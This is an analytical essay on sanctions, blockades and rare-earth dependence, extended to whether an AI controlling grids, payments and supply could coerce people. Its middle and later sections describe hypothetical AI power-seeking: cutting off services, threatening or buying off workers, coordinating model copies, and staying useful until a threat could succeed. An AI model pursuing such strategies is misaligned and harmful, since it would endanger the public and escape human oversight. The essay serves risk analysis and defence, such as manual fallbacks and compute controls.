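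New mines and factories will weaken China's hold over the next few years, though unevenly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now runs Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years at nearly twice the market rate. The guarantee is meant to prevent another bankruptcy if Chinese producers cut their prices. MP plans to have the capacity to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year from 2028. That is more than the roughly 7,000 tonnes the United States imports directly from China each year, but many more magnets arrive inside finished goods, and MP's planned capacity is only a few per cent of Chinese output.

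Dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace. Lynas began producing dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, the first commercial output outside China, but in small amounts. Until such plants produce more, a cutoff of the heavier metals could stop factories within weeks. Each short extension of the truce reminds American companies and the Defense Department of that threat and gives them another reason to pay for alternatives.

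## Whether an AI that controlled infrastructure could coerce more reliably

China could stop American car factories within weeks because they had almost no other source of magnets. Some AI researchers worry about a much wider dependence on AI. If AI systems came to run electricity grids, payments, deliveries and communications, a system with aims of its own could gain power over people by withholding these services, without weapons. Nobody has seen an AI system attempt this, so the arguments rest on theory and on what happened when people tried something similar.

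Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that can plan and understands its situation would tend to seek money, computing power, energy and infrastructure if its goals differed from what its designers intended. A faulty system could also do a lot of harm without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs a grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. It would be seeking power only if it also tried, say, to stop people from removing its influence over the grid.

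Carlsmith thinks an AI could control automated factories and grids more easily than ones that need human workers. Where it needed workers, it could pay them, make them promises, persuade them or threaten them. But an AI that wanted power would still have difficulty getting it, because it would face monitoring, human opposition and other AI systems.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose power to AI without any AI seeking it. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. Governments have served their people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would need them much less. People might become so dependent on AI that a later threat would work, though the process itself isn't coercion because nobody threatens anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?*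 (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technology keeps advancing while people lose power. The criticism has some merit, since chip factories and power stations need working economies and governments.

### Closing the leaks

Smugglers, neighbours and black knights (states that help the target) have weakened nearly every embargo, sanction, siege or blockade imposed by humans. An AI that ran grids, ports and banks all over the world could in principle shut them all out, leaving the target with no outside supplier and no border to smuggle across. It could also monitor trade continuously and block a smuggler's payment as well as the cargo.

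All of this assumes that the AI controls infrastructure nearly everywhere at once. If it controlled the infrastructure of only one country, the neighbours would still have food, fuel and generators, and a strong reason to help, since they might be next. The AI market is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses connect to their own software, and warns that many companies could suffer failures at the same time. But coercion would also require separate copies of a model, working for thousands of different customers, to share an aim and act on it together. Carlsmith thinks copies might coordinate much better than human groups do. Other AI systems might still side with people, or supply them for a price as commercial black knights do.

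People can also run some infrastructure by hand, as Ukrainians did after a cyberattack on 23 December 2015. Intruders in a regional electricity company's control systems had disconnected 30 substations. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) says those substations were off for three hours and that the attack also affected other parts of the grid. According to CyOTE's *Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025), the affected companies sent engineers to operate substations manually and restored power in six hours.

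Dragos' *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* credits the recovery mostly to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand, because they had long dealt with lightning and broken equipment. They then had to manage without automation for almost a year. The case is encouraging, but the recovery depended on equipment that people could operate by hand and staff who remembered how. The intruders also did little lasting damage to the grid. A utility that had let those skills lapse would have taken longer to recover, and some services have no good manual version. People can pay in cash, but no bank could settle a country's transfers by hand at anything near the normal volume.

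Stored food, wells, solar panels and diesel generators would reduce the loss further, at least for a while. An AI without capable robots would also depend on people to replace transformers and mend power lines, including some that supply its own data centres.

### Who would feel the loss

Even a complete cutoff fails if the rulers are sheltered from its effects or do not expect relief. In the inequality used earlier, a complete cutoff cost the target 10% of GDP a year. An AI that stopped electricity, payments and deliveries together could do far more damage, because people could not easily use one to make up for the loss of another.

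Suppose the cutoff would cost 50% of GDP a year and the rulers expect it to last three years. The numbers are again invented. The last two columns of figures are percentages of one year's GDP.

| Case | p (chance of relief) | w (rulers' share) | l (leakage) | Left side | Stakes | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered rulers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 22.5 | 8 | yields |
| Sheltered rulers, good fallback | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.75 | 8 | resists |
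| Relief very doubtful | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | resists |
| Demand for lasting authority | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 75 | 100 | resists |

In the first row, the rulers yield even though they feel less than a third of the loss, so an AI that could do this much damage would have an advantage over most human senders. The advantage disappears if people can replace 70% of what they lose, or if hardly anyone believes the promise of relief. In the last row, the AI demands lasting authority over the country, which the rulers value far more than an ordinary policy.

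An AI could also try to raise w by aiming the losses at the people who decide. Governments tried this with targeted sanctions and did no better than with ordinary ones. But rulers under targeted sanctions can usually still get money, fuel and guards from their own state, and an AI that ran the state's payments and supplies could cut off that support. This might work well on individuals but would work less well on governments, because colleagues can overrule or replace a minister who gives in to protect a personal bank account.

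Offering rewards might work better than imposing losses, as Russia's gas discount did in Ukraine. Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as supplying goods and services. People who are offered a reward have no attack to unite against and no reason to smuggle. They also have less reason to prepare for a cutoff, so a later threat to cut them off is more dangerous.

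### Whether anyone would believe the promise

For small demands, an AI's promise of relief could be more believable than a government's. It could restore electricity to one district at a time as people complied, much as Libya and the United States exchanged concessions in stages. No election or change of president would interrupt the deal. People would still have to guess the AI's long-term goals, with only a short record to judge by.

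Larger demands are different. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) applies the idea from the study of war that a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to impose terms it prefers. In its model, people and an AI reach one agreement now and another later, when the AI is more capable and less dependent on them. People can stop that change from happening, and they do so whenever they expect the later agreement to leave them worse off than the present one, even if some other later agreement would have been better for both sides.

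A binding promise would prevent that waste, but by then the AI might be able to outthink whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore recommends making such arrangements while people can still halt the AI's development.

This is a much stronger form of the fear that made Saddam Hussein reluctant to concede. If the AI demands control over more infrastructure, yielding makes it more powerful and its promise less reliable. People who understood this would resist early, when resisting would do them less harm. They might still yield in an emergency, since a government whose hospitals have no power may accept a promise it doesn't trust.

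### When coercion turns into brute force

An AI with complete control of infrastructure would not need to coerce anyone to get what that infrastructure provided. It could send the electricity to its own data centres and leave people with whatever remained. This would be brute force rather than coercion, because it would work whether or not people yielded.

The long record of failed sanctions is weak evidence about an AI that controlled infrastructure, because those sanctions could succeed only if the target's rulers chose to give in. Sieges are a closer comparison, and in recent ones the besiegers usually had to attack, or threaten to, as well as starve the people inside. An AI that controlled the supplies but had no machines or people able to enter a building might have to wait a long time.

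Coercion matters most at the intermediate stage, when an AI controls a good deal but still needs human labour. Withholding supplies may then hurt the AI as well, and the sender's own losses matter a lot. In the worked example from Eaton and Engers's model, a target as patient as the sender complies halfway. If the sender's costs fall to zero, the same formula gives F_T/C_T = 1/0.5 = 2, which is more than full compliance, and the target's patience makes no difference. An AI would therefore be a very strong sender if it lost nothing by causing a blackout, but not if it needed repair crews and ran on the same grid.

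An AI's dependence on human workers is some comfort, but many rulers have coerced workers they depended on. Dependence gives workers power only if they can act together. Mohseni finds that if an AI can get an input it needs from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with no more than it would have if bargaining failed, however badly the AI needs that input. For example, engineers in one country could undercut those in another.

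An AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. It could still make people worse off, without threatening anyone, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

### How such control could grow

In late 2026, AI systems are a long way from controlling infrastructure, at least in electricity. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). They also use it for inspections, outage modelling and customer service (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning to help plan new grid connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*).

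These are mostly planning and advisory jobs, and an engineer who distrusts a forecast can ignore it. The US Energy Department wants to go further and is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

Partial control would be visible, and people could make themselves less vulnerable to it, as Europe did after losing Russian gas. In September, New York regulators started an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, citing a "growing dependency", as Robert Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must describe their systems twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. The state could use these reports to identify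 where it needs people with manual skills, though reporting alone wouldn't maintain those skills. The reports may be hard to compile, since an expert told Wilden's publication that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

Dependence is most likely to grow where AI works well. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that lets an AI manage its supplies. Within six months, officers can't easily override its decisions without disrupting operations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that people may leave a system running even when they know they should take it offline, because a business or public service relies on it or they have staked their reputations on it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on AI in critical infrastructure, adds that operators may trust a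 system too much and it may act faster than they can check. They could then still have the formal authority to intervene but be unable to use it in time.

Germany became more dependent on Russian gas after the cutoffs of 2006 and 2009, which is a precedent for ignoring a visible risk. Carlsmith doubts that early failures by weaker AI systems would be enough of a warning, partly because more capable systems would be better at foreseeing which behaviour people would catch. Competition would also push companies to keep using systems they did not fully trust. But Carlsmith also expects serious incidents to bring recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, and notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors.

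Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish handing decisions to AI from permanently losing power. People who hand over decisions may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. How often utilities practise running without AI may therefore matter more than how much AI they use.

If an AI meant to coerce people, its first serious cutoff would reveal the danger and prompt them to harden their systems. Unless it won a great deal at once, it could expect its next threat to be weaker, so it would do better to wait and go on being useful. The dangerous period would then be the years before any threat, when there would be no visible sign of coercion.

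### Withholding power and chips from an AI

People can also use blockades against AI systems, which need chips, electricity and repairs and for now rely on people for all three. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips and that most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Governments could track new chips, inspect the large clusters and forbid training above a set limit. As a last resort, they could disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival countries verify that they had done so.

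Cutting the power to a data centre is usually not coercion, because it doesn't require the AI to choose anything. It becomes coercion only if people threaten a cutoff to make the AI behave, which requires an AI that has aims, understands the threat and expects the power to stay on if it complies.

Mohseni's model gives a rough measure of how long people's bargaining power lasts against an AI that doesn't care about them. They can remain as well off as before AI only if

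x < 1 − θ + γ

where x is the share of all resources they need for that, θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the loss they could inflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same output. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that x is 0.2. If the AI needs people for half its output, the right side is at least 0.5 and a good bargain may be possible. If it needs them for only 5%, and they could destroy another 5%, the right side is 0.1 and no such bargain exists. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that θ rises and γ falls as AI becomes more capable.

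Denying resources is much more effective before a dangerous model exists than afterwards. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Better methods also keep reducing the computing power that training requires. Barnett cites estimates of the reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After three years, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 at the slow rate and less than one at the fast rate. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long a limit on large clusters would last, though restrictions on research might make it last longer.

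Leaks would be a problem here too. Smugglers have already taken very large numbers of chips past American controls, and an AI with money could find human black knights. Mohseni adds that control of chips gives power to whoever holds the chokepoint, which may be one government or a few companies rather than people in general.

The harm to the sender would also grow. If hospitals, banks and grids ran on AI, cutting it off would immediately hurt their users, and the government that ordered the cutoff might lose support as fast as Jefferson did over his embargo. Barnett would therefore let people keep using existing safe systems while stopping the training of more dangerous ones. For an AI that had already spread beyond its developers' control, Barnett cites a RAND report on measures as extreme as trying to shut down the global internet. Even that might not work, and it would cut people off from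 many of the services the shutdown was meant to protect.
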